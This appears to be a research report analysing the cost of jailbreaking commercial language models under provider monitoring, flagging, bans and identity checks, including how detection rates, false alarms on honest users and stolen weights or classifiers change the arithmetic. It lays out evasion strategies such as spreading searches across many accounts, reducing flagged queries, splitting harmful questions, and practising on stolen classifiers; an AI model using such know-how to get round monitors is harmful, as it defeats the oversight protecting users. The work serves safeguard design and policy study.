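The researchers set the threshold so that ordinary pictures, sent in random order, would cause a report 0.1% of the time. Two standard attacks averaged about 14,700 and 325,000 queries and caused 288 and 6,377 reports, or one every 51 queries in both cases. That is almost as fast as the detector can work, because it needs 50 earlier pictures and clears its memory after each report. The researchers' most effective attack against their own detector still caused 97 reports, or one every 138 queries.

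The same design would miss a jailbreak that takes 20 queries, because the attack would be over before the detector had 50 earlier queries to compare. Its false-alarm rate would probably also be higher with real customers, because they don't send pictures in random order, and a series of similar pictures, such as 60 photographs of the same dog, looks rather like an attack.

*Blacklight* (2020), which presents a later detector, argues that clearing the memory after each report lets most of an attack's queries through, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could still succeed. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) concludes more generally that attackers can adapt to detectors that remember queries.

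### Why a flagged query costs more

If flags can close an account, the total number of queries is a poor measure of what an attack costs. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed counting flagged queries separately:

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

Here $c_0$ is the small cost of sending any query, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger cost that a flag adds. In the existing attacks tested on an image classifier, 50% to 84% of the queries were of the kind that a security system would flag.

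If a provider closed an account after ten flags during a jailbreak search, and a replacement cost the attacker $1, each flag would cost ten cents, while the Institute paid $0.0005 per query to Anthropic's system. If half of the Institute's 660,000 queries caused flags, an attacker with ordinary accounts would pay $33,000 for replacement accounts on top of $330 for the queries.

Ranking attacks by query count alone can put the more expensive one first. At the same prices, an attack with 1,000 queries and ten flags costs $1.50, while one with 100 queries and 90 flags costs $9.05. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers publish both the total number of queries and the number flagged. Jailbreak studies usually give only the total, so it is hard to tell which attack a provider would notice first.

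An attacker can sometimes replace flagged queries with unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to cause between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flags, though some of the new versions sent hundreds of times as many unflagged queries. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, point out that unflagged queries also cost the attacker something. Their example is the social network X, which allows 2,400 posts a day and, by their account, suspends users after about five to ten violations. An attack with 100 flagged posts and a million unflagged ones would get about ten accounts suspended. But if the attacker opened a new account each time one reached its daily cap, the unflagged posts would require about 400 accounts.

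Sending extra queries to avoid flags is much less of a burden on the AI services whose rate limits are public. At 4,000 requests per minute, a single account could send a million short unflagged queries in about four hours, provided it stayed within its token and spending limits.

### How many honest accounts a rule would catch

Greenblatt's calculation counts a user as caught once the monitor notices a single query. A provider that acted on one flag would also catch a great many innocent people. Take a million honest accounts that send 100 requests each, and a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. If the errors are independent, the chance that an honest account collects at least $m$ flags is

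$$P(\text{at least } m) = 1-\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\binom{100}{j}(0.001)^j(0.999)^{100-j}.$$

For one flag this is $1-0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$, or about 95,000 accounts. The number falls to about 150 accounts for three flags and fewer than one for five, so waiting for a few more flags seems to solve the problem almost completely.

In practice the errors cluster, because a classifier reacts to the subject of a request and people keep returning to their own subjects. A virologist may mention dangerous pathogens every day, while someone who writes advertisements may never do so. The last column of the table assumes that 1% of the accounts belong to biologists, who have 5% of their harmless requests flagged. It lowers everyone else's rate so that the average stays at 0.1%:

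| Flags before the provider acts | Honest accounts caught, errors spread evenly | Honest accounts caught, errors clustered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95,000 | 59,000 |
| 3 | 150 | 8,800 |
| 5 | fewer than one | 5,600 |
| 10 | fewer than one | 280 |

The five-flag rule now catches more than half of the 10,000 biologists and almost nobody else. If the service also had 100 attackers and the rule caught them all, only about one in 57 of the accounts it caught would belong to an attacker. A provider could reasonably use such a rule to choose accounts for closer review, but an automatic ban would mostly remove biologists. The 5% figure is an illustration, and a provider would have to measure the real rate for each group of customers.

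The provider also has to let flags expire. If it never did, and each of the million accounts sent 100 requests a month, the five-flag rule would catch about 7,700 honest accounts within a year, even if the errors were spread evenly across accounts.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred bad queries are plenty to alert a defender. That seems right for one person's account, but a large business's account could have as many harmless queries wrongly flagged within a week.

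No threshold fully removes the trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of image detectors that look for similar queries can catch, and shows how those limits depend on the false alarms the defender will accept.

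### A search of 660,000 queries and an attack of five

A long search stands out under almost any of these rules. If half of the 660,000 queries were flagged, the attacker would have 330,000 flags. A user who sent 660,000 harmless requests would get about 660 flags at the average rate and 33,000 at the biologists' rate.

A provider can still notice a search divided among many accounts. With 20,000 accounts, each would send 33 queries and receive about 16 flags, while an honest biologist sending as many would receive one or two. The accounts would also be sending variations of the same few requests, which a provider could notice by comparing accounts. The main uncertainty with a search of this size is whether the provider reacts before it ends.

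An attack of five queries is much harder to detect. If the classifier blocks the first four and the fifth succeeds, the account has four flags, and the five-flag rule never applies. A three-flag rule would catch the attacker, but it would also catch 8,800 honest accounts. The average biologist in the example collects five flags in a week of 100 legitimate requests. The attacker's four blocked requests would probably be near-copies sent within a few minutes, but so would the chemist's rephrased questions. A person or another model would have to read the requests to tell the two apart.

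Sometimes reading the requests wouldn't help either. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A hunter or a party organiser might ask at least the last two questions.

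### What monitors have caught in tests

Brown and colleagues tested attacks that split a harmful question into parts that could each pass for ordinary curiosity. A weaker model on the attacker's own computer wrote the parts and combined the answers. The best version answered 50.6% of fifty difficult biology questions correctly with at most twelve calls to GPT-5 per question, compared with 13.3% for PAIR and 1.3% for asking directly. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing would have got some right.

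The study then measured how well classifiers could recognise such requests. It used the AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks and 0.60 on the split-up questions. Training it on examples of the attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

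Brown and colleagues selected up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, from as many as 400, and had a model judge the user by reading them together. This worked better than looking at only the most recent prompts, because harmless traffic could push the evidence out of a short record. Judging users instead of single prompts raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for a large Llama model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the specially trained Llama Guard. False alarms still increased considerably for every detector in the study when attackers mixed in many harmless queries.

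These users were artificial, made by drawing prompts at random from harmful and harmless sets. Real biologists might be harder to distinguish from attackers, since their questions would also be related to each other. The method also assumes that the provider can trace each query to the person who sent it, which is difficult when an attacker uses many accounts.

A more recent paper, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), tested when monitors raise the alarm. It ran 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In some transcripts, a user split a harmful task into three to thirteen requests. A monitor got credit only if its first flag came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the overall goal.

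In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a password-stealing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the user before the agent did anything harmful, and a flag at message 71 would come after the theft. On split-up tasks, monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 when the scoring ignored the timing of flags, but all the monitors were poor at raising their first flag within the right period.

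Pramod and colleagues allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which is far too many for a large service. If 100 of a million conversations were harmful, a monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate that caught all 100 would also flag about 100,000 harmless ones. The monitors also read one transcript at a time, so the results don't show how well they would connect requests from separate conversations or accounts.

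### What providers run, and how quickly they act

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes two tools the company uses to look across conversations. Clio groups conversations by what they have in common, and hierarchical summarisation summarises individual conversations and then summarises the summaries. Anthropic says these tools, together with classifiers, helped it find and ban the accounts behind several misuse operations.

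A provider can also follow a group of accounts over time. Anthropic reports that MiniMax, one of the Chinese developers it says copied Claude's abilities, redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic must have linked the accounts to know this, though it may have done so afterwards from its logs. Recognising the group did not end the problem, because resellers replaced banned accounts with new ones.

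Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *Transparency Hub*. That is about 63,000 a day, so automated systems presumably make most of the decisions. The total covers many kinds of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so we can't tell from it how many jailbreak searches the company stopped. Ban counts also leave out any searches the company missed.

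Published cases have the same limitation, because a provider can describe only the operations it found. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the most notable, rather than the most typical, operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The report doesn't give the date of the first flag, so the three weeks may not be how long Anthropic took to react. Misuse of a stolen key is also hard to detect, because the account has a real customer's history and its owner may still be using it.

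Three weeks is a long time compared with the attacks themselves. In the same group of cases, one breach of a software company went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. A monitor that searched the logs once a day could correctly identify such an attacker but be too late to stop the theft.

Providers may also have a reason to delay a ban, because an immediate one can show an attacker which query gave them away. Chen and colleagues suggest closing accounts only at certain points in the sequence of queries, spaced so that an attacker gets at most 10% more queries after detection. This delay is reasonable during a long search for a jailbreak, but makes less sense when someone is already collecting harmful answers.

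Privacy limits how much a provider can examine. Clifford notes that monitoring can compromise privacy, but that a company can report on general patterns of misuse without its staff reading individual conversations. A provider can also store less. The image detector of Chen and colleagues keeps the short list of numbers instead of the picture, and the method of Brown and colleagues needs only 30 prompts from each user. However, a reviewer deciding whether a flagged biologist is dangerous will usually need to read what the biologist wrote.

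Detection also depends on how long the provider keeps its records. The usual 30 days of records would cover, at any one time, at most a fifth of an attack spread evenly over 150 days. Providers have even less to search for business customers who are exempt from storage. Keeping flagged conversations for longer, as Anthropic may do with consumer accounts, helps only with attackers who set off the classifiers, because conversations containing only harmless-looking questions wouldn't be flagged.

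## What a ban costs the attacker

When a provider catches an attacker, the attacker loses at least one account. How much this sets the attacker back depends mostly on how hard it is to get another account and how many accounts the attack uses up.

### What the rules forbid and how providers enforce them

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid both "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing", and people who break the rules may lose access or face other penalties. OpenAI's terms of use also forbid getting around rate limits. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits jailbreaking without the company's prior permission. It also bars users from opening several accounts to avoid detection, coming back through another account after a ban, or giving access to someone Anthropic has banned. A replacement account therefore breaks the policy even if it has sent nothing harmful, and Anthropic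 can close it as soon as the company recognises the owner.

Under Anthropic's policy, running into a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation. When the company suspects a violation, it may warn the user or slow, limit, suspend or close the account. For customers who connect their own programs to Claude, Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that warnings depend on violations across the whole account, so one employee's violations count against everyone who shares it. Anthropic may also put an organisation on hold while its members' own accounts stay in good standing.

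Under its procedure for biology and chemistry, OpenAI sends a warning email, usually allows seven days' grace, and then cuts off the whole organisation's access to GPT-5. Where OpenAI instead blocks a single user's identifier, it says it currently can't unblock it. But the company that runs the product is responsible for stopping blocked users from opening new accounts, so the block is only as strong as that company's sign-up checks. The company has some reason to take those checks seriously, because it can lose its own access after repeated violations.

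OpenAI temporarily suspends access in response to suspicious cybersecurity activity. It suspends a single user only after human review and warnings, and only if the customer has supplied user identifiers. Without them, the customer's whole organisation may lose access to the models concerned, so one attacker on a product with 1,000 users can interrupt the service for the other 999.

OpenAI may warn ChatGPT users who try to bypass safety filters, and it may permanently close their accounts if the violations continue. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess flagged activity in context. If they find a bannable offence, OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

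OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It says a case can meet its criteria even if the user never states a target, a method and a time. But only a small share of cases reaches the in-depth investigation that precedes a referral, and most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only OpenAI and the user. Greenblatt's plan, which included referrals to the FBI, was much harsher. An attacker who is still using a set of test questions to search for a jailbreak may show no plan to hurt anyone in particular, so the likely penalty today is losing the account.

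### Identity checks in 2026

A provider that knows who its customers are can ban a person, not just an account. By August 2026, Anthropic had introduced identity checks for only "a few use cases", according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. The customer must show a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept scans, photocopies or digital IDs. A business must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images.

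The privacy policy that permits these checks took effect on July 8. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* quotes a spokesperson as saying the requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts were flagged for possible violations. OpenAI requires identity or age verification for some accounts and may disable accounts that don't complete it. So for most customers of both companies, a ban is probably still tied to an email address and a means of payment.

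Checking more people's identities would not be very expensive for the provider. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) puts the cost of an ordinary identity check at less than $2 per user, paid once. This figure is little guide to what an attacker would have to spend to get past the check.

At that price, a provider could ask someone for identification instead of banning them. In the earlier example of a million honest accounts with clustered errors, a ten-flag rule caught 280 people, who would cost at most $560 to check, and a five-flag rule caught 5,600, who would cost at most $11,200. A wrongly flagged biologist would lose a few minutes, while an attacker would have to give up either anonymity or the account, so the provider could act on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban. But the check makes a later ban cost the attacker more only if the provider also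 compares new customers with the people it has already banned.

### A ban measured in hours

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues gives a method for measuring how much a ban hinders an attacker. Their hypothetical developer suspends users who repeatedly send suspicious requests, then warns them, then bans them. In the worst cases, a person reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities.

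The developer adds a time penalty for each ban its testers would have received instead of actually banning them. The penalty still gives testers a reason to avoid attention. With real bans, they would spend their time reopening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks, and the results would vary more between testers.

A second team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity check. The developer can't ask its testers to use illegal methods, so experts estimate how much time those methods would save a criminal. The developer needs to do this only once for each version of the check.

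In symbols, if an attacker spends $J(r)$ hours on jailbreaking to get $r$ answers, receives $K(r)$ bans on the way, and needs $b$ hours to recover from each, the safeguards cost

$$E(r) = J(r) + b\,K(r)$$

hours in total. Clymer and colleagues then assume that the attacker makes the same progress as with an unguarded model, but later. If an attacker with an unguarded model would send $Q$ requests per unit of time, the chances of success are related by

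$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

Take a novice who needs 90 answers and can use three a day, the most that the safety case expects to be worth having. With an unguarded model, the project takes 30 days. Now let each answer require two hours of jailbreaking, and let every third answer bring a ban. The result depends almost entirely on $b$:

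| Time to recover from one ban | Time lost to 30 bans | Whole project, in eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 hours | 53 |
| One working day | 240 hours | 82.5 |
| One working week | 1,200 hours | 202.5 |

The novice would hardly notice the bans in the first row, but in the last row the bans take up about three quarters of the project. The developer compares these times with expert estimates of how long novices are willing to keep going. In the safety case, only projects of more than two weeks count as serious attempts.

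The method explicitly assumes that the AI model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, so it counts the delay from a ban but leaves out the price of a new account and the fear of a police visit. That probably understates how much a ban hinders a novice with less than $30,000. But using a single value of $b$ may overstate the delay from later bans, because someone who has got past a check once knows how to do it again. The authors call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also say this kind of argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause serious harm, since the attacker may have finished before the first ban.

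### How many accounts a search would use up

A simple formula gives the number of accounts an attacker would lose. If an attack takes $Q$ target queries, a share $f$ of them cause flags, and the provider closes an account after $m$ flags, the attacker loses

$$A = \frac{Q f}{m}$$

accounts. For the UK AI Security Institute's search of 660,000 queries, the earlier assumptions of a flag on every second query and a ban after ten flags give

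$$A = \frac{660{,}000 \times 0.5}{10} = 33{,}000.$$

Both assumptions are guesses, and other values give very different totals:

| Share of queries flagged | Flags per ban | Accounts lost | Account price at which bans cost as much as the $330 of queries | Account price at which bans cost $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 66 | $5 | $455 |
| 1% | 10 | 660 | $0.50 | $45 |
| 10% | 10 | 6,600 | $0.05 | $4.55 |
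| 50% | 100 | 3,300 | $0.10 | $9.09 |
| 50% | 10 | 33,000 | $0.01 | $0.91 |
| 50% | 1 | 330,000 | $0.001 | $0.09 |
| 90% | 10 | 59,400 | $0.006 | $0.51 |

In the main example, bans become the larger expense as soon as an account costs more than a cent. Each account lasts for 20 queries, and 20 queries cost the Institute about a cent. The general break-even price, with $c$ as the price of one query, is

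$$p = \frac{c\,m}{f}.$$

The ratio of account costs to query costs doesn't depend on the length of the search, because a search ten times as long needs ten times as many accounts and ten times as much money for queries.

The last column matters more for a novice. If half the queries were flagged and ten flags brought a ban, a novice with $30,000 couldn't finish the search if accounts cost more than about 91 cents each. If the provider flagged only 1% of queries and banned accounts only after 100 flags, the same novice could afford to finish at up to $455 per account.

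OpenAI requires $5 in purchases for its lowest paid tier, which gives one indication of what an account might cost. Under the main assumptions, the Institute's search of 800,000 queries against OpenAI's classifier would use up 40,000 accounts. Opening them all at that tier would require $200,000 of credit. The queries themselves would cost only $210, so nearly all of the credit would be unspent when OpenAI banned the accounts. The loss would be smaller if OpenAI refunded unused credit, and an attacker who paid with stolen cards would pass the loss on to someone else.

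These totals assume that the provider closes each account the moment it reaches its tenth flag. If the provider takes longer, each account lasts for many more queries. At 1,000 queries per minute, with half of them flagged:

| Delay between the tenth flag and the ban | Queries per account | Accounts lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 33,000 |
| One minute | 1,020 | about 650 |
| One hour | about 60,000 | 11 |
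| One day | about 1.4 million | 1 |

Delaying a ban by one minute saves the attacker more accounts than allowing ten times as many flags. With a one-hour delay, a novice could afford more than $2,700 for each of the 11 accounts. If each attempt had to wait for earlier replies, the search would run more slowly and the attacker would lose more accounts, about 110 at 100 queries per minute.

Human review and notice periods protect innocent customers from hasty bans, but they also cause this kind of delay. A provider could avoid it by suspending a suspicious account immediately and reviewing it afterwards. OpenAI's temporary suspensions for cybersecurity activity work somewhat like this. If every account lost access for seven days after its tenth flag and then resumed with a clean record, an attacker with 1,000 accounts would need about 32 weeks for the 660,000 queries, and one with 20,000 accounts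 would need only a week. To stop an attacker with that many accounts, the provider would eventually have to make the suspensions permanent.

A provider can also raise the attacker's cost per ban by closing linked accounts, and OpenAI says it may close a user's other accounts. If every ban in the main example also closed nine accounts that the attacker had barely used, the attacker would need about 330,000 accounts for the search.

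An attacker who works on one question at a time loses far fewer accounts than one who searches for a universal jailbreak. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, He and colleagues report 31 queries per harmful answer, with 40% of them blocked. At that rate, an attacker would collect about 12 flags per answer and, under the ten-flag rule, lose about 124 accounts over 100 answers. At $1 each, the accounts would cost $124, compared with $33,000 for the universal jailbreak search. An attacker who asked about biological weapons would probably lose more, because companies defend that subject more heavily.

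A novice who buys a finished jailbreak avoids the losses that come with searching for one. The hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe therefore pays rewards for jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might conceivably spend.

### Evidence from 24,000 fraudulent accounts

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. This is the best public evidence on whether anyone could get 33,000 accounts.

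With a ban after every 20 queries, 24,000 accounts would allow 480,000 queries, or 73% of the search in the main example. Completing the search would take another 9,000 accounts. An organisation that can arrange 24,000 accounts can probably arrange 33,000, so bans alone would not reliably stop it.

The three companies behind the average of about 670 exchanges per account differed widely. Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, each averaged at least 3,400 exchanges, 170 times as many as an account in the main example would get before its ban.

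The accounts lasted that long partly because the requests looked harmless. In one example from Anthropic, the prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its conclusions on real data. A classifier for weapons or hacking content wouldn't normally flag such a request. The warning signs were the tens of thousands of variations, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all aimed at the same narrow ability. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic also noticed shared payment methods and synchronised timing. A jailbreak search would produce some of the same patterns but would also trigger the content classifiers, so its accounts would probably be banned sooner.

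Anthropic's report also doesn't give the price of the accounts, how long each one lasted, or how many of the 24,000 replaced banned ones. If most were replacements, the bans had some effect and the attackers could afford them, but if most ran at the same time, the campaigns hardly tested the bans. The reseller that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers, who may have helped to pay for the lost accounts. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, so it has an interest in presenting the campaigns as large. It says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same behaviour.

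We can learn little from the report about a novice working alone, because all three companies had staff, money and a commercial reason to keep going after each ban. A lone novice might give up long before replacing a hundred accounts by hand.

Providers have since made it harder to maintain large numbers of accounts. Anthropic says it has strengthened verification for the kinds of accounts fraudsters exploited most and built tools to detect coordinated activity across many accounts. The version of OpenAI's policies effective November 20, 2026 requires services to get the company's approval before giving other people direct access to its models.

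Anthropic's ban totals have also risen sharply. Anthropic reported 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, and 11.4 million in early 2026. The increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or stricter rules on where customers may live, so we can't infer from it whether accounts have become harder to replace. A search that used up 33,000 accounts would add about half a day's worth of bans at the 2026 rate of 63,000 a day, too few for an outsider to detect in the published totals.

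When an attacker uses someone else's account, the loss from a ban can fall on the owner. Anthropic described a case in 2026 in which criminals used a company's stolen key. Closing the account would have ended the criminals' access, but it would also have interrupted service for an innocent customer.

### Bans on people who did nothing wrong

Anthropic (2026) reports that 398,000 people appealed against a ban between January and June 2026, and that it overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of appeals. In the previous half-year, it overturned 1,700 out of 52,000, or about 3%. Some of the later decisions may concern earlier bans, so the two periods are not perfectly separate.

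The 42,000 figure probably understates the number of mistaken bans, because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the users who didn't appeal had been innocent as often as those who did, there would have been about 1.2 million mistaken bans in total. The true number is probably well below that, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal and many banned accounts may have been disposable ones that nobody wanted back.

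Even a successful appeal takes time, and Anthropic warns on its appeals page of longer waits than usual after a recent launch. In the meantime, an attacker can keep working from another account, which an honest customer can't do without breaking the rules. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer says OpenAI closed their organisation's account after they used its programming tool to write commands for moving their own servers. The story is unconfirmed, but it fits OpenAI's warning about false alarms in its cybersecurity checks.

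Researchers who test safeguards have a harder problem, because their queries look like an attack. At about six blocked queries per request, someone who repeated the 100-request test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by He and colleagues from an ordinary account would collect about 600 flags, enough for 60 bans under the ten-flag rule. A criminal could go through 60 accounts, but a university researcher using their real name would have to stop after the first, since Anthropic forbids returning through another account. Strict enforcement therefore hinders honest testers more than dishonest ones, and would leave outsiders with less evidence about how well the safeguards work.

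OpenAI and Anthropic both let some people apply for permission. OpenAI grants exceptions to particular partners case by case and may attach written terms. Its cybersecurity access programme approves a person or service for a particular project and model, and the most specialised models require more than proof of identity. Anthropic adjusts its safeguards for users approved through its cybersecurity and life-science verification programmes. These programmes mainly help people whose ordinary work sets off the classifiers. Anyone who wants to test Claude by jailbreaking it still needs Anthropic's authorisation, for example through a reward programme.

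Wybitul proposes a more general system in which the provider would by default refuse questions that could be harmless or dangerous, and answer them only for users with suitable credentials. In his biology example, basic knowledge would stay open to everyone, gene-editing protocols would require an identity check, and questions about the surface proteins of viruses would require a biosafety certificate. He estimates that even a crude version that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

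This would spare a certified virologist many of the flags that now count towards a ban. It would also link people's names to what they ask, which Wybitul recognises as a surveillance risk, and it could shut out researchers in countries that don't issue the required certificates. He suggests approving these researchers manually in the meantime. An AI safety researcher with no biology qualification would still need another route.

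One such route is a safe harbour, a public promise not to ban or sue people who test a system in good faith and report what they find. It would protect researchers whom the provider might not choose as partners, including those whose results could embarrass it. But attackers could claim the same protection. Under the assumptions of the main example, one account that the provider had promised not to close would replace 33,000 ordinary ones for an attacker. A provider offering a safe harbour would therefore need to know who the testers were before they started, and would probably have to keep its classifiers on and limit the exemption to an agreed set of test questions.

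## What holding the weights would save

Someone who runs a stolen model on their own machines has no account for the provider to ban. Stealing the weights removes nearly all of the cost of queries for a thief who only wants the model's help, but much less of it for one who wants to attack the provider's service.

In the reading assistant example, a reader with a copy of the assistant can collect every ending at home. Someone who wants the publisher's website to reveal endings to other readers still has to make an attack work on the website, and can use the copy only to practise. A more serious attacker might want a bank's assistant to leak customers' data, which a copy of the underlying model wouldn't contain.

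### Getting answers from a stolen copy

The research organisation RAND (2024) argues in *Securing AI Model Weights* that a thief who has a model's weights needs only two more things to use the model freely. One is the computing power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. The other is the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and thinks a thief might be able to work it out from them.

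At RAND's price, 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost less than 50 cents, but only machines that stay busy are likely to run that cheaply. According to RAND, the weights of leading models take up terabytes. Holding even one terabyte would take at least 21 chips with 48 gigabytes of memory each. If each chip rented for $1 an hour, the thief would pay $21 an hour however few questions they asked. A novice who rented the chips for an hour a day for 30 days, to get three answers each day, would pay $630.

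NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests can work. A thief who rents chips could therefore still lose an account, though the rental company would be less likely than the model's developer to look for dangerous questions.

The stolen copy would still refuse harmful requests at first, because the developer trained it to, but the thief can retrain or alter it until it stops, and can leave out any separate classifiers. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that safeguards on models anyone can download are "effectively meaningless". The same applies to a stolen model. The provider also can't repair a weakness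 in the copy, so a jailbreak that works on it once will keep working.

The thief also avoids detection while using the model. In September 2026, Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts and strengthened its safeguards with what it had learned. CBS News notes that Anthropic could do this partly because the model ran on a system it oversaw. If the same people had used a stolen copy, Anthropic would have had no conversations to examine.

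This thief therefore spends nothing on target queries and pays for computing instead of use queries. But the thief could have had most of this without stealing anything, because some developers publish their weights. The UK AI Security Institute reported, based on outside data, that open models were between four and eight months behind closed ones. Moonshot says its open model Kimi K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, but did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. An attacker who can get the help they want from an open model can skip both the theft and the search for a jailbreak on a provider's service, so theft saves queries only when the attacker needs the closed model's extra ability.

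### Practising for an attack on the service

An attacker who wants to affect the provider's own service can use the copy as a private test bench. They can try thousands of inputs on it and send only the best ones to the service. How much this saves depends on whether they also stole the classifiers:

| Cost of attacking the service | With a copy of the model only | With copies of the model and its classifiers |
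|---|---|---|
| Search queries to get past the model's refusals | Gone | Gone |
| Search queries to get past the classifiers | Remain | Gone |
| Rate limits, flags and bans during the search | Remain for the classifier search | Gone |
| Warning to the provider before the attack | Likely | Only if it notices the theft or the final tests |
| An account or another way to deliver the attack | Remains | Remains |
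| A few queries to confirm that the attack works | Remain | Remain |
| Risk that an update breaks the attack | Remains | Remains |

With both copies, an attacker might need only 20 confirming queries. If half of them were flagged and ten flags brought a ban, the attacker would lose one account. A monitor with an independent 1% chance of noticing each query would catch the attacker about 18% of the time. It would almost certainly catch an attacker who ran a search of hundreds of thousands of queries on the service.

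An attacker who holds only the main model's weights saves much less. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a basic jailbreak found by a person was enough for the main model, and all 660,000 queries in the search against Anthropic's system targeted the classifiers.

The Institute didn't publish how many queries it took to find the basic jailbreak. Suppose it took 10,000, the most that Hughes and colleagues allowed for each request in their tests of random variation. A thief with a copy of the model could have made those attempts in private, but would still have had to send the other 660,000 of the 670,000 queries to the service. The theft would have reduced the queries sent to the service by 1.5% and saved hardly any accounts.

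A stolen copy of the model would save the attacker the most queries on subjects that the provider's classifiers don't cover. On those subjects, the model's own refusals may be the only thing that blocks a request, so the attacker could do nearly the whole search in private.

By Kaneko and Baldwin's reasoning, an attacker who stole the classifier would also need far fewer attempts to find a jailbreak. On the service, the attacker learns only whether the classifier blocked an attempt, but someone who runs the classifier can read its confidence score and see which attempts came close to getting through.

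Providers therefore have good reason to store their classifiers separately from their main models. This may be harder with Anthropic's newest design, because a thief with the main model could compute the numbers used by the design's first stage. The thief would lack only the first stage's formula and the larger classifier that follows it. Both are probably much smaller than the main model, and so easier to copy unnoticed.

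Stealing the weights without the classifiers suits a thief who only wants answers, but one who wants to attack the service still lacks the part they most need to practise on.

The stolen copy also goes out of date. If the provider retrains its model or classifiers, an attack that worked on the copy may fail on the service, and the attacker may have to query the service to find one that works. A provider that discovered the theft could retrain them for this purpose. The copy is therefore most useful soon after the theft and while the theft remains secret.

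### Gradient search takes more computation

Holding the weights also lets an attacker use gradient search, which black-box access doesn't allow. The attacker calculates how small changes to the input would affect the model's answer, and uses the direction of improvement, called the gradient, to choose the next change. One might expect this to find a jailbreak with less effort, because it uses much more information than a refusal contains.

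Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues tested this in *Risk Under Pressure* (June 2026) by comparing attacks by how much computation they used. They studied ten small open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. On nine of them, they ran gradient search, the iterative refinement method PAIR and a set of hand-written templates, with up to ten steps per request. They used the tenth to test whether jailbreaks carry over between models. The requests came from two standard test sets, of 200 and 100 requests, and the team repeated each run ten times.

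They counted computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as one addition or multiplication. A model with $N$ weights uses about

$$C \approx 2NL$$

operations to process $L$ tokens. An 8-billion-weight model therefore needs about 1.6 trillion operations, or 1.6 TFLOPs, for an input of 100 tokens. The totals include the target model, any helper model and the model that judges the answers.

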